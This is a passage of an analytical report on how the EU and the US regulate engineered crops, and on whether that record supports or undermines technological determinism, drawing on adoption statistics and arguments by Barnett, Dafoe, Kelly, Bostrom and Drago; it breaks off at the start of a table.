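# How far regulation can redirect a general purpose technology: evidence from engineered crops in the EU and the US

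## How Europe and the United States came to regulate engineered crops differently

Engineered crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed directly in the laboratory. In older breeding, a breeder crosses two plants and keeps the best offspring, and so can use only genes that the crop and its near relatives already carry. Genetic engineering removes that limit. It is a general purpose technology, meaning that many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those industries. Drug companies use it to make insulin, detergent makers use it to produce enzymes, and since the 1990s seed companies have sold engineered maize, soybeans and cotton.

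The European Union and the United States had the same science and largely the same seed companies, but they regulated engineered crops in opposite ways. American farmers have grown these crops commercially since 1996. Allmark's thesis *When Law Governs Science* (Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, 2025) puts their share of US maize, cotton and soybeans at over 90 percent. In the EU, only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, has been grown commercially in recent years. People usually sum up the legal difference by saying that Americans regulate the product and Europeans regulate the technique. This is a fair first description of how a plant comes under review, but it omits who makes the final decision, which has mattered more for some crops.

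### Inserting genes and editing them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. To give a plant a new gene, a laboratory joins the gene to a promoter, a DNA sequence that switches it on in plant cells, and inserts both into the cells. One common method uses *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by passing some of its own DNA into them. Scientists replace the tumour genes with the gene they want. Another method fires tiny DNA-coated metal particles into plant tissue. Neither method controls where the gene ends up in the plant's DNA, so the laboratory grows whole plants from many altered cells and picks a healthy one in which the gene works. Breeders call each successful insertion an "event", and regulators generally review crops event by event. If the gene comes from a species that could not have crossed with the crop, the plant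 is transgenic.

Two kinds of transgenic crop dominate the market. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a particular weedkiller, most often glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a field after the crop comes up and kill only the weeds. Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills certain insects, such as the caterpillars that bore into maize stalks. Many seeds have both traits.

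Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen site. With the most common tool, CRISPR-Cas9, a short guide molecule steers a cutting enzyme to a matching sequence, and the cell repairs the cut, often with a small error that disables the gene. A laboratory can also supply a repair template to change a few letters of the DNA or insert a longer piece. Breeders can then remove the editing tool by crossing the plants, which leaves an altered gene and no foreign DNA. Laboratories cannot always tell such a plant from one with a natural mutation, as the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the EU's new regulation on these plants. A law that covers only some techniques is hard to enforce if an inspector cannot check which one a breeder used.

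Technique-based rules require approval for a plant because of how it was made, whatever its traits, while product-based rules require approval because of what the plant is or does. For example, breeders have produced weedkiller-tolerant plants by treating seeds with chemicals that cause random mutations, and engineers have produced them by inserting a gene. A pure product-based rule would cover both plants or neither, while a technique-based rule might cover only the engineered one.

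### The American system

The United States has no statute written for approving engineered crops. Scientists set limits on their own gene-transfer experiments at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, and the National Institutes of Health issued laboratory guidelines the next year. When field tests approached in the 1980s, the White House science office divided regulation among existing agencies under existing laws. Its 1986 Coordinated Framework rests on the principle that agencies should regulate products for their characteristics and risks, not for the process used to make them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Three agencies took part, each with its own criteria for which products it regulates.

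The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates plant pests, organisms that injure plants or make them sick. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) extended that power to engineered organisms. Under the rules now in force, an engineered plant is a "regulated article" if the gene's donor, its recipient or the vehicle used to insert it is a plant pest, or if APHIS has reason to believe that the finished plant is one. The test covered most early transgenic crops, even though crops such as maize are not pests, because *Agrobacterium*, a common vehicle, is a plant pest and a popular promoter came from a plant virus. The American system is therefore less purely product-based than its founding principle. A plant made with *Agrobacterium* can be regulated while another with the same new trait, made with metal particles and no pest DNA, is not. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond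 likewise writes in *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) that review depends largely on whether a developer used a plant pest during development.

A developer who is unsure whether a plant is regulated can write to APHIS through its "Am I Regulated?" process. If it is, each field trial needs a permit or, for familiar crops and traits, a faster notification. To sell the seed freely, the developer then petitions for "nonregulated status". APHIS compares the plant's pest risk with that of the unmodified variety, publishes its draft assessment for public comment and issues a determination. The developer carries the burden of proof, but once APHIS finds that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified variety, it no longer has jurisdiction and must release the plant from regulation.

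The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that a plant makes in its own tissue, so a Bt crop needs EPA registration. A crop that only tolerates a weedkiller does not need registration, but the EPA separately decides whether farmers may spray that weedkiller on it. In 2023 the agency exempted some low-risk plant-made pesticides from registration.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for food and feed. Its 1992 policy on foods from new plant varieties applies the same safety law to engineered foods as to other foods. A company needs formal approval before sale only if the change adds a substance that is not already generally recognised as safe, and the company makes the initial judgement. The FDA invites developers to consult it before they sell but does not require them to, and it reaffirmed this arrangement in guidance on gene-edited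 plants in February 2024.

In 2020 the USDA tried to bring its part of US regulation closer to the product principle. Its SECURE rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, and it replaced petitions with a quicker review of whether the remaining plants posed a plausible risk. Reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight, while maize growers welcomed the rule and hoped for further changes. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because the USDA had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The pre-2020 regulations came back into force at once. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency reopened permits and "Am I Regulated?"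 inquiries on 8 January 2025, notifications on 7 February and petitions on 3 March.

The restoration had a limited effect on gene editing, because an edited plant with no pest DNA generally falls outside the old definition too, and its developer can get a letter confirming this. At its *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026), APHIS reported that it had answered 69 requests for such letters in fiscal year 2025, in an average of 28 days compared with 190 historically. It also reported that it had cut its target for deciding petitions from 15 months to six.

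The USDA does not intend to keep the old rules. In May 2026, its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether it should still distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones. In June it sent the White House an interim rule for review. The rule was meant to exempt plants that the EPA already regulates and products that the USDA has already cleared, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The petition route was still in use in November, when APHIS asked for comment on an insect-resistant maize from the seed company Pioneer. The agency's draft assessment had already concluded that the maize was unlikely to pose an increased pest risk, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

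### The European system

European governments wrote new law for genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, required approval before anyone released a GMO into the environment or sold one. A company applied to the authority of one member state, and if another state objected, all of them voted. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive and required a fuller environmental risk assessment and monitoring after sale. Regulation 1829/2003 then set up a central approval procedure for genetically modified food and feed, including crops grown for those uses, and a companion regulation added rules on labelling and tracing.

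The EU regulates engineered crops according to the technique used to make them. It counts an organism as a GMO if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Plants produced by radiation or chemical mutagenesis meet that definition, but legislators exempted them because of their long record of safe use. In 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, refused to extend the exemption to newer methods of mutagenesis, which put gene-edited plants under the same rules as transgenic ones. Those rules still cover them because the 2026 regulation, which will treat many edited plants much like conventional ones, applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

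To get approval to grow an engineered crop in the EU, a company submits a dossier to a national authority, which forwards it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks since 2002. EFSA assesses health and safety and asks one national authority to assess the environmental risks. This should take six months, but the deadline is suspended whenever an assessor asks for more data, and authorities in every other member state may also send in questions. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member states. Approving or rejecting the draft requires a qualified majority, now 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population. If there is no such majority either way, the draft goes to a second vote at a higher level, and if that is also inconclusive, it returns to the Commission.

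The European approach rests on the precautionary principle, which allows a regulator to restrict something when science cannot settle how risky it is. The Commission's formulation covers cases where an evaluation does not establish the risk "with sufficient certainty". Nobody has defined how much certainty is sufficient, and Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait (2019), in *Political Influences on Biotechnology-based Innovation for European Agriculture*, argue that this gap lets governments present objections of principle as requests for evidence.

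### One maize in both systems

Bt11, a maize from the seed company Syngenta that resists caterpillars and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate, illustrates the difference. The USDA and the FDA had already cleared it in the United States when its dossier reached the French authorities in 1996, and the EPA cleared it later that year.

The EU approved Bt11 maize for import as food and feed in 1998, but not for cultivation. From about 1998 to 2004, amid public opposition, the EU approved no new transgenic crops, a halt that became known as the de facto moratorium because no law had ordered it. Syngenta had to resubmit its dossier as the EU changed its laws and institutions. In 2003 the French authority gave a favourable opinion, and authorities in eleven other states replied with 73 questions and comments, of which Mastroeni and colleagues classed 41 as requests for data or clarification and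 17 as challenges to the rigour of the company's studies. EFSA also assessed the maize favourably in 2005, but in 2007 the Commission concluded, on precautionary grounds, that farmers should not grow it. After EFSA reviewed the literature again in 2008 and kept its view, the Commission reversed its position and drafted an approval.

The governments voted on 25 February 2009, thirteen years after the first filing. Their votes were weighted at the time, and either approval or refusal needed 255 of the 345. Six governments with 91 votes supported approval, twelve with 127 opposed it, seven abstained and two took no part. The opponents had more than enough votes to block approval. The supporters had exactly enough to block refusal, which would have received only 254 votes even if every other government had backed it. In Mastroeni and colleagues' interpretation, nothing then obliged the Commission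 to decide, and the application stalled.

Their study came out of a joint project with Syngenta and drew on the company's files. This does not affect the dates and votes, but the interpretation of governments' questions depends to some degree on the company's point of view, since a government may ask for more data because it wants delay or because it wants the data. Their other case, the glyphosate-tolerant maize GA21, looks more like delay. The Czech authority stopped the clock for 715 working days in all, and of 43 challenges to the rigour of Syngenta's work, 36 came from Austria and Germany, both long opposed to the crops. This count suggests a wish for delay but does not prove it.

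Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic reviewed Bt11, so whether technique or product triggers review cannot explain why American farmers could plant it and most European farmers never could. The trigger matters a great deal for a gene-edited plant with no foreign DNA, because the USDA may have nothing to review while the EU still requires a full application.

In the United States, an application can fail if APHIS finds a pest risk, if the EPA refuses to register a plant-made pesticide, or if the company cannot answer the FDA's questions and gives up. Each agency rules on its own subject, and no politician votes on individual crops. Court rulings can still cause delays, as the loss of the 2020 rule showed, and so can agency backlogs. One recent petition moved fairly quickly. APHIS opened Bayer's petition for rootworm-resistant maize to public comment on 8 July 2025 and published its clearance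 the following March, according to APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance* (2026).

A European application can stop at any of the scientific stages too, and then at several political ones. The Commission may draft a refusal against EFSA's advice or delay drafting a decision, and the member states may reach no majority. Even after approval, several governments, including Austria's and Germany's, used "safeguard clauses" to ban crops. Since 2015 a state has also been able to opt out of growing an approved crop on grounds other than safety. The EU's legislators hoped that governments able to opt out would stop blocking approvals for other countries, but the deadlock continued.

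The main legal events run as follows.

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US | The White House publishes the Coordinated Framework |
| 1987 | US | APHIS issues its first rules on engineered organisms |
| 1990 | EU | Directive 90/220 introduces approval before release or sale |
| 1992 | US | The FDA places engineered foods under existing food law |
| 1998 | EU | The EU approves MON810; the de facto moratorium begins |
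| 2001 | EU | Directive 2001/18 replaces Directive 90/220 |
| 2003 | EU | Regulation 1829/2003 creates the central procedure for food and feed |
| 2004 | EU | Approvals resume, ending the moratorium |
| 2006 | EU | A World Trade Organization panel finds undue delay in EU approvals |
| 2015 | EU | Member states gain the right to opt out of cultivation |
| 2018 | EU | The Court of Justice places gene-edited plants under GMO law |
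| 2020 | US | The USDA issues the SECURE rule |
| December 2024 | US | A federal court strikes down the SECURE rule |
| 2025 | US | The USDA restarts its pre-2020 procedures |
| June 2026 | US | The USDA sends an interim replacement rule for White House review |
| June 2026 | EU | The EU adopts its regulation on gene-edited plants, applicable from July 2028 |

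## What technological determinism claims and what it predicts for biotechnology

Technological determinism is the view that physics, prior knowledge and competition set the path along which technology develops, and that policy can hardly alter it. Writers also use the name for a separate idea, that technology shapes society. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, argues for example that ploughing rewards physical strength, so societies that farmed with hoes left more of the valuable work to women and became less patriarchal. A person can believe that and still think a government could have kept the plough out. Europe and the United States adopted opposite rules for the same crops, so their record can test only the claim about technology's path.

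### The strong claim and its limits

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state technological determinism about as strongly as anyone has in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they argue that full automation will come whoever builds it. They extend the argument to every technology, claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers such as banning one technology or promoting another only delay the water.

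The argument for technological determinism starts from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom proponents quote, thought this was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

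Plant engineering is an example of simultaneous invention. In January 1983, teams from Monsanto, Washington University in St Louis and Ghent in Belgium reported at the same meeting in Miami that they had put foreign genes into plant cells. If Monsanto had never taken up biology, someone else would probably have made an engineered plant at about the same time. But the teams' work was not fully independent, since they read the same journals and used the same bacterium. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor or firm can hold a technology back, but much weaker evidence that a continent cannot refuse a technology once it exists.

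Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, citing the Aztecs as an example of a society that reached the same solutions as Europe without contact. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet it also had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

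They then narrow the claim considerably. They argue that the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal, gas and dams make electricity for almost the same price, so a country can constrain nuclear power cheaply. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which failed because people smuggled the designs out, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed in the 1990s. Their claim that Catholic monarchies failed to stop Protestantism by censoring the printing press is weaker, because Spain censored heavily and stayed Catholic.

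Human cloning fits determinism worst, since no country has developed it. Barnett and colleagues grant that it looks like a genuine counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive edge. They therefore end up defending a conditional claim, that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

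Engineered crops meet this condition only in part. Farmers see the advantage within one season, but few people would call the advantage of a better maize seed overwhelming, and it has substitutes, including insecticide sprays, other weedkillers and conventional breeding. If Europe refused engineered crops for decades, that would count against the claim about all technologies but not against the conditional one, whose defenders could group the crops with nuclear power.

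### Bans as postponements

Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, made a milder claim in his book *What Technology Wants*. As *Technology is both constructive and destructive* (2011) summarises it, prohibitions in effect only postpone a new technology, because people will adopt it in the end. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly lists inventions that societies have banned on a wide scale, including crossbows, large sailing ships, bathtubs, blood transfusions, vaccines and the internet. But readers recognise these items because the bans failed, and the list could not include a product that a ban had prevented from ever appearing.

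Kelly's claim also means little without a timescale. *Water Above the Ocean* extends the image of the stream, noting that water can stay frozen on a mountain for centuries. A thirty-year delay to a crop lasts most of a farmer's working life. The paper adds that the route matters even if the destination does not change. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

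The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. It sets no deadline. Bostrom stresses that the conjecture is not true by definition. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or if people kept doing research but never developed some important technology that they could have developed. He thinks that neglected capabilities will usually arrive anyway, by an indirect route or because general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

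Bostrom allows that funding can change which capabilities come sooner, that the order may affect how things turn out, and that people may not use a capability they have. Thirty years of crop records can hardly test his conjecture. Insect-resistant plants already exist, so humanity has that capability whether or not French farmers are allowed to sow them, and a crop that nobody has made yet may still be made later.

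### Competition as the mechanism

If technological development leads to a particular outcome, some mechanism must push reluctant societies towards it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed one in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars of technology were by then using "determinism" mainly as a criticism, but Dafoe treated it as a set of related claims, some of them sound.

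A February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, covered several theories in the family of technological determinism. Technological politics is the idea that people build their aims into things, as the planners of the Paris boulevards did when they made it easier for cavalry to reach riots. Technological momentum is the idea that a system resists change once people have sunk money and expertise into it, as American cities have with cars. Another strand emphasises unintended consequences, which push societies in directions nobody chose. Some scholars try to explain very long trends, such as the finding that the deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they uncover. Momentum can also sustain a refusal to adopt a technology. Once Europe had built approval bodies and labelling rules for engineered crops, some people had a stake in keeping them.

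Dafoe thinks that much of the disagreement over determinism comes from the scale at which scholars look. Those who study inventors and meetings see choices, and those who study centuries see trends. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some explain waves by wind, others by thrown rocks, and one notices that the water level follows the Moon. All of them are right about something, and those who study wind would be wrong to dismiss the Moon because they cannot see how it pulls. Europe's crop rules cover three decades and one continent, which is between these two scales, so neither approach obviously fits them.

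His mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, works by selection. A society can ignore a useful technology as long as nobody else uses it. Once a rival does, the rival grows richer or stronger, and the others must copy it or lose resources to it. His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Villagers kept many guns to drive off wild boar, but Japan fell far behind in weapons. The sea and foreign indifference protected Japan's choice for some two hundred years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon in 1853. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

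Economic pressure can have the same effect more gently. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that Britain's small local power stations suited its preference for local democracy. Britain kept them until the cost became excessive, then built a national grid. Governments can also imagine defeat or decline and change course before it happens, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing real planes.

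This theory leaves Europe a lot of room to choose. Its largest rival in farming is a military ally, and Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in modern times. The EU is also rich, and economists dispute how much it gave up by refusing the crops. Its size also helped, since one set of rules governed approvals across the bloc and a French maize grower did not have to compete with a German neighbour who could plant something better, though both competed with imports. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection, that full determinism assumes humanity will stay as badly coordinated as it is now. The EU is an example of better coordination, at least among its members.

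### Societies that choose

The opposing tradition took shape among sociologists and historians in the 1980s. In its best-known study, published in 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while other riders thought it dangerous. Inventors introduced air-filled tyres to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at them until the tyres won races. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the safety bicycle, with its two equal wheels and a chain, won because these groups came to agree on what a good bicycle was, and that its victory only looks inevitable in hindsight. Their account of the decisions is convincing, but the whole world ended up with much the same bicycle, as a determinist would have expected.

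The political theorist Langdon Winner fits neither camp neatly. He wrote about technology slipping out of human control and also argued that some technologies favour certain kinds of politics. Nuclear power, for example, needs central management and a security force to guard it, while solar panels let a town run its own supply. If he is right, a country choosing between them is also partly choosing how it is governed, and voters might reasonably want a say.

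Dotson (2015) describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised among scholars of technology, and studies how citizens come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. This belief can help to fulfil itself, because people who expect to lose do not organise. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, reports the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument for why opponents who do organise go to governments. People can support a new technology by buying it, but those who dislike it can only decline to buy it, and have no control over what everyone else does. The magazine gives the EU's slowing of engineered crops as a current example. On this account, regulation gives opponents an influence that the market denies them, though how long that influence can last is a separate question.

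### Whether the strong claim can fail

Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) replies to the Mechanize essay point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to help workers compete with automation, so both sides have a business interest in the answer. His best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations all invented. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago answers that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The example shows that a society can leave an efficient solution unused for a very long time. It also fits Dafoe's theory, because carts arrived with the Spanish conquerors.

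Drago also points to renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years when it could not compete with coal, and now it can. This is evidence against the idea that technologies come in a fixed order, since public money moved one forward, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that bans only delay technologies. Dafoe suspects that people overstate such cases and that costs would often have led to the same path whatever early investors chose.

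According to *Human agency at stake*, a commentary on the exchange, Ilija Lichkovski replies that chance matters because a few people and events have outsized effects on history, so technologies develop along different paths where a determinist expects them to converge. It is easy to accept that a few events matter enormously, and the 2018 court ruling on gene-edited plants is one in the history of engineered crops. The dispute is over whether such effects last, which a general observation about history cannot settle.

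The most serious objection to the strong thesis is Drago's claim that nobody could prove it wrong. If a technology arrives late or never, the thesis's defenders can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, with the delay or absence as their only evidence. Drago is partly right, because Barnett and colleagues give no measure of "overwhelming" and no time limit. But their argument about cloning is not circular. A clone needs some twenty years to grow up, so anyone could have predicted slow benefits before any government passed a ban.

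The thesis can be tested if someone measures a technology's advantage separately from the outcome, which is possible for crops. American farmers were free to choose engineered seed, and they came to use it for nearly all their maize, cotton and soybeans. That is decent evidence that the seed was worth having, whatever Europe did. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology's use, but they deny that anyone can forgo it entirely. To refute them, a critic would need to find a technology that nobody developed for decades even though it would have brought large, quick benefits and had no close substitute. That evidence is the hardest to get, because an undeveloped technology has no buyers whose choices could show what it was worth.

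Opponents of determinism, who argue that society shapes technology, also need a claim that evidence could refute. People make every technology, so a historian can find decisions behind any outcome, whether it is the worldwide spread of the safety bicycle or the Aztecs' lack of carts. If convergence means that people chose alike and divergence means that they chose differently, no historical record could count against social shaping. Its defenders have to predict that two societies with the same knowledge and similar wealth, but different politics, will end up with different technology and that the difference will last. They would be wrong if European and American farmers soon grew the same crops, or if Europe dropped its rules as soon as they cost anything.

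People on either side of the debate can also protect a theory by choosing which history counts. *No True Scotland* examines the reasons given for ignoring premodern societies that took unusual technological paths, and finds that none draws a defensible line. For example, if "civilisation" means a society with writing, roads and stone monuments, then all civilisations built them by definition. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the best of these reasons, that technical change follows a clearer path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome. Determinists cannot use it to dismiss the crop case, because the EU and the US are both rich, modern market economies that compete with each other.

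### Four outcomes of regulation

Whether regulation "works" is too coarse a question for this dispute. It helps to separate four outcomes, which can occur together.

- **Delay:** the same technology arrives later. European farmers plant the same maize as Americans, fifteen years after them.
- **Displacement:** the same work goes on in another country. A company closes a laboratory in Germany and carries on the project in Missouri.
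- **Redirection:** people develop different products or techniques from those they would otherwise have developed. A breeder who cannot sell a transgenic potato looks for another way to get the same resistance, or works on another crop.
- **Foreclosure:** nobody anywhere pursues a product or line of development for decades.

A determinist can accept any amount of delay or displacement, because neither changes the path of technology. Redirection and foreclosure do change which technologies exist. Redirection can be unplanned, since a rule that blocks one path sends researchers down others whether or not regulators considered them. Dafoe doubts that people can often steer technology on purpose, because they would have to spot two workable paths before the market does and then foresee where each leads. Evidence that regulation redirected a technology therefore does not by itself show that anyone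 controlled where it went.

Foreclosure is the hardest of the four to establish. A product may be missing because it did not work or because nobody wanted it, so the best evidence is a project that succeeded in field trials and then stopped for reasons its developers attributed to the rules. An apparent foreclosure may also end, which would make it a long delay. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that bans or crushing regulation have halted progress in single industries while the rest of society moved on, and gives American nuclear power as an example. No reactor that the United States began building after 1978 entered service until 2023. Other countries kept building reactors, so by the definition above this was a delay with some displacement, because foreclosure requires a worldwide stop.

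### What each position predicts for Europe's crops

The arguments come down to four theses, which lead to different expectations about the same record. The strong thesis is the Mechanize essay's broad claim that choices hardly matter. Kelly holds the delay-only thesis. Dafoe holds the competition-dependent thesis, and Barnett and colleagues come close to it when they narrow their claim. Drago, Pinch and Bijker would need to commit to the social-shaping thesis.

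| Thesis | EU planting | Research location | Product mix | Life of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reaches American levels within a few years | Hardly matters, since the same work goes on somewhere | The same crops and traits in much the same order | Short, because farmers and firms evade the rules or governments drop them |
| Delay-only | Stays low, then catches up | Leaves or slows, then returns | The same products, later | Limited, and the old rules give way completely |
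| Competition-dependent | Stays low while refusal is cheap | Follows the markets where firms can sell | Unchanged for the most profitable crops, open to change for the others | Long, until governments fear falling behind |
| Social-shaping | Stays low while the public objects | Follows public priorities, with more work on other techniques | Lastingly different, with some products missing everywhere | As long as the political coalition behind them lasts |

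Planting figures alone will do little to settle which of the four theses is right. Low planting in Europe after thirty years would seriously weaken the strong thesis, but the other three all allow for it, and someone who argues that adoption is only delayed can always ask for another decade. The location of research is better evidence about displacement than about the theses, since all four are compatible with a laboratory moving abroad and doing the same work there.

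Product mix distinguishes these theses better. If companies everywhere developed the crops and traits they would have developed anyway, and Europe just declined to grow them, then European politics changed little beyond what European farmers planted. But the rules had a much wider effect if development of virus-resistant fruit or improved vegetables stopped worldwide after producing working plants. The competition-dependent thesis predicts more specifically that this will happen to small crops, where no rival gains enough to pressure others to adopt the technology, and seldom to maize or soybeans.

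The delay and competition accounts both predict that a restrictive rule will end, so its end is not enough to distinguish them. The EU has now voted to relax its law for many gene-edited plants. If regulation only delays a technology, the EU should soon relax its law for transgenic crops too. If competition between countries drives the change, European politicians should have argued about falling behind America and China. But if the EU keeps its old law for transgenic crops, regulation will have redirected the technology by giving European breeders a reason to use gene editing instead for as long as the difference lasts.

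Trade complicates all these comparisons. Europe buys American grain, so a company in Iowa may drop a crop because European importers would refuse it. The American record then includes some of the effect of European rules, so the gap between the US and Europe understates how far those rules changed which crops the world developed.

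## Planting records: who grew engineered crops

Farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of engineered crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. About 70,000 of those hectares were in the EU, nearly all of them in Spain. Under the strong determinist thesis, European planting should have reached American levels within a few years, but after almost thirty years it is still far below them. It is hard to say how much of the gap European rules caused, because pests, water, prices and shoppers also influence what farmers sow.

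### Where the figures come from

The American figures are the most reliable. Each June the USDA asks randomly chosen farmers whether they planted maize, soybean or upland cotton seed engineered to tolerate herbicides, resist insects or both. The survey for USDA's *Acreage* (2026) sampled about 90,300 farm operators, and the sampling error on the engineered share of maize is about half a percentage point. The figures before 2000 are less reliable because they come from two other surveys that covered fewer states and counted some conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant varieties. USDA's *Adoption of Bioengineered Crops* therefore cautions against comparing them directly with later figures.

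Spain's Ministry of Agriculture estimates the area of engineered maize by dividing the seed sold, which companies must declare, by an assumed sowing density. For 2005 to 2019, the ministry's *Superficie de maíz genéticamente modificado* assumed 85,000 seeds per hectare. For 2024, its *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* divided the number of 50,000-seed doses by 1.9, which implies 95,000 seeds per hectare. The same sales now give about a tenth fewer hectares, so part of Spain's recorded decline comes from the change in assumed density.

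No agency surveys the whole world, and USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* states that the department does not collect data on seed use abroad. Most global totals come from two organisations. AgbioInvestor, a market-research firm in Scotland, runs the free database GM Monitor, and ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes engineered crops, sells a rival report. For 2024, AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives 209.8 million hectares, including land planted with farmer-saved seed. Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops* quotes ISAAA's total of 218.7 million hectares for the same year.

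About half of that difference is in the United States, where AgbioInvestor counts 75.4 million hectares and ISAAA (2026) counts 79.9 million. The USDA's numbers are closer to AgbioInvestor's. Multiplying the planted areas for 2025 by the engineered shares gives about 72.7 million hectares of maize, soybeans and cotton, and the smaller engineered crops add perhaps 2.6 million.

AgbioInvestor makes mistakes too. Its 2024 announcement reported that Europe's engineered crop area grew by 179,000 hectares, which is more than Europe's entire engineered crop. A tenth of that growth would fit the 37 percent rise it also reported. AgbioInvestor first put the 2023 total at 206.3 million hectares, but *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, from Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of the crops, later gave 202.9 million from the same database. A change of one or two percent in a single year therefore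 means little.

### Adoption in the United States

Engineered soybean seed was scarce in 1996, the first year of commercial planting. The table gives the percentage of each crop's area. Seed with both traits counts in both columns.

| Year | Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | Herbicide-tolerant maize | Bt maize | Herbicide-tolerant cotton | Bt cotton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 17 | – | 8 | 10 | 15 |
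| 1999 | 56 | 8–9 | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| 2001 | 68 | 8–9 | 19 | 56 | 37 |
| 2025 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 93 | 91 |
| 2026 | 95 | 89 | 82 | 90 | 86 |

Varieties with any engineered trait made up 95 percent of soybeans, 92 percent of maize and 94 percent of upland cotton in 2026. All three shares were slightly lower than in 2025, and the two-point drop in maize is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The share of Bt maize fell by more than that, while more farmers chose maize that only tolerates weedkillers. In Nebraska, the share of maize with only that trait rose from 7 to 19 percent in one year.

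Farmers adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans almost as fast as companies could supply the seed, but Bt maize initially stalled at around a fifth to a quarter of the maize crop. Part of its apparent fall after 1999 may come from a change of survey, since the 1999 survey covered only seven leading maize states. Until 2003, Bt maize protected mainly against the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalks, and adoption stalled because many farmers had too few borers to justify buying the seed. The USDA suggests that adoption rose later because companies introduced varieties that also resisted rootworm and earworm. Companies also combined Bt with herbicide tolerance, and by 2026 seed with both traits covered 79 percent of American maize.

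The early American figure is therefore the fairer comparison for MON810, which also protects only against stalk borers and has no herbicide tolerance. Spanish farmers look reluctant compared with the 82 percent of American maize that now has a Bt trait, but not compared with the 19 to 26 percent that had one around 2000.

### Countries that started late

Many countries began planting engineered crops years after the United States, and their records show what happened once the delay ended. The dates and shares below come from AgbioInvestor's *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2024).

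| Country and crop | First planting | Share of the crop |
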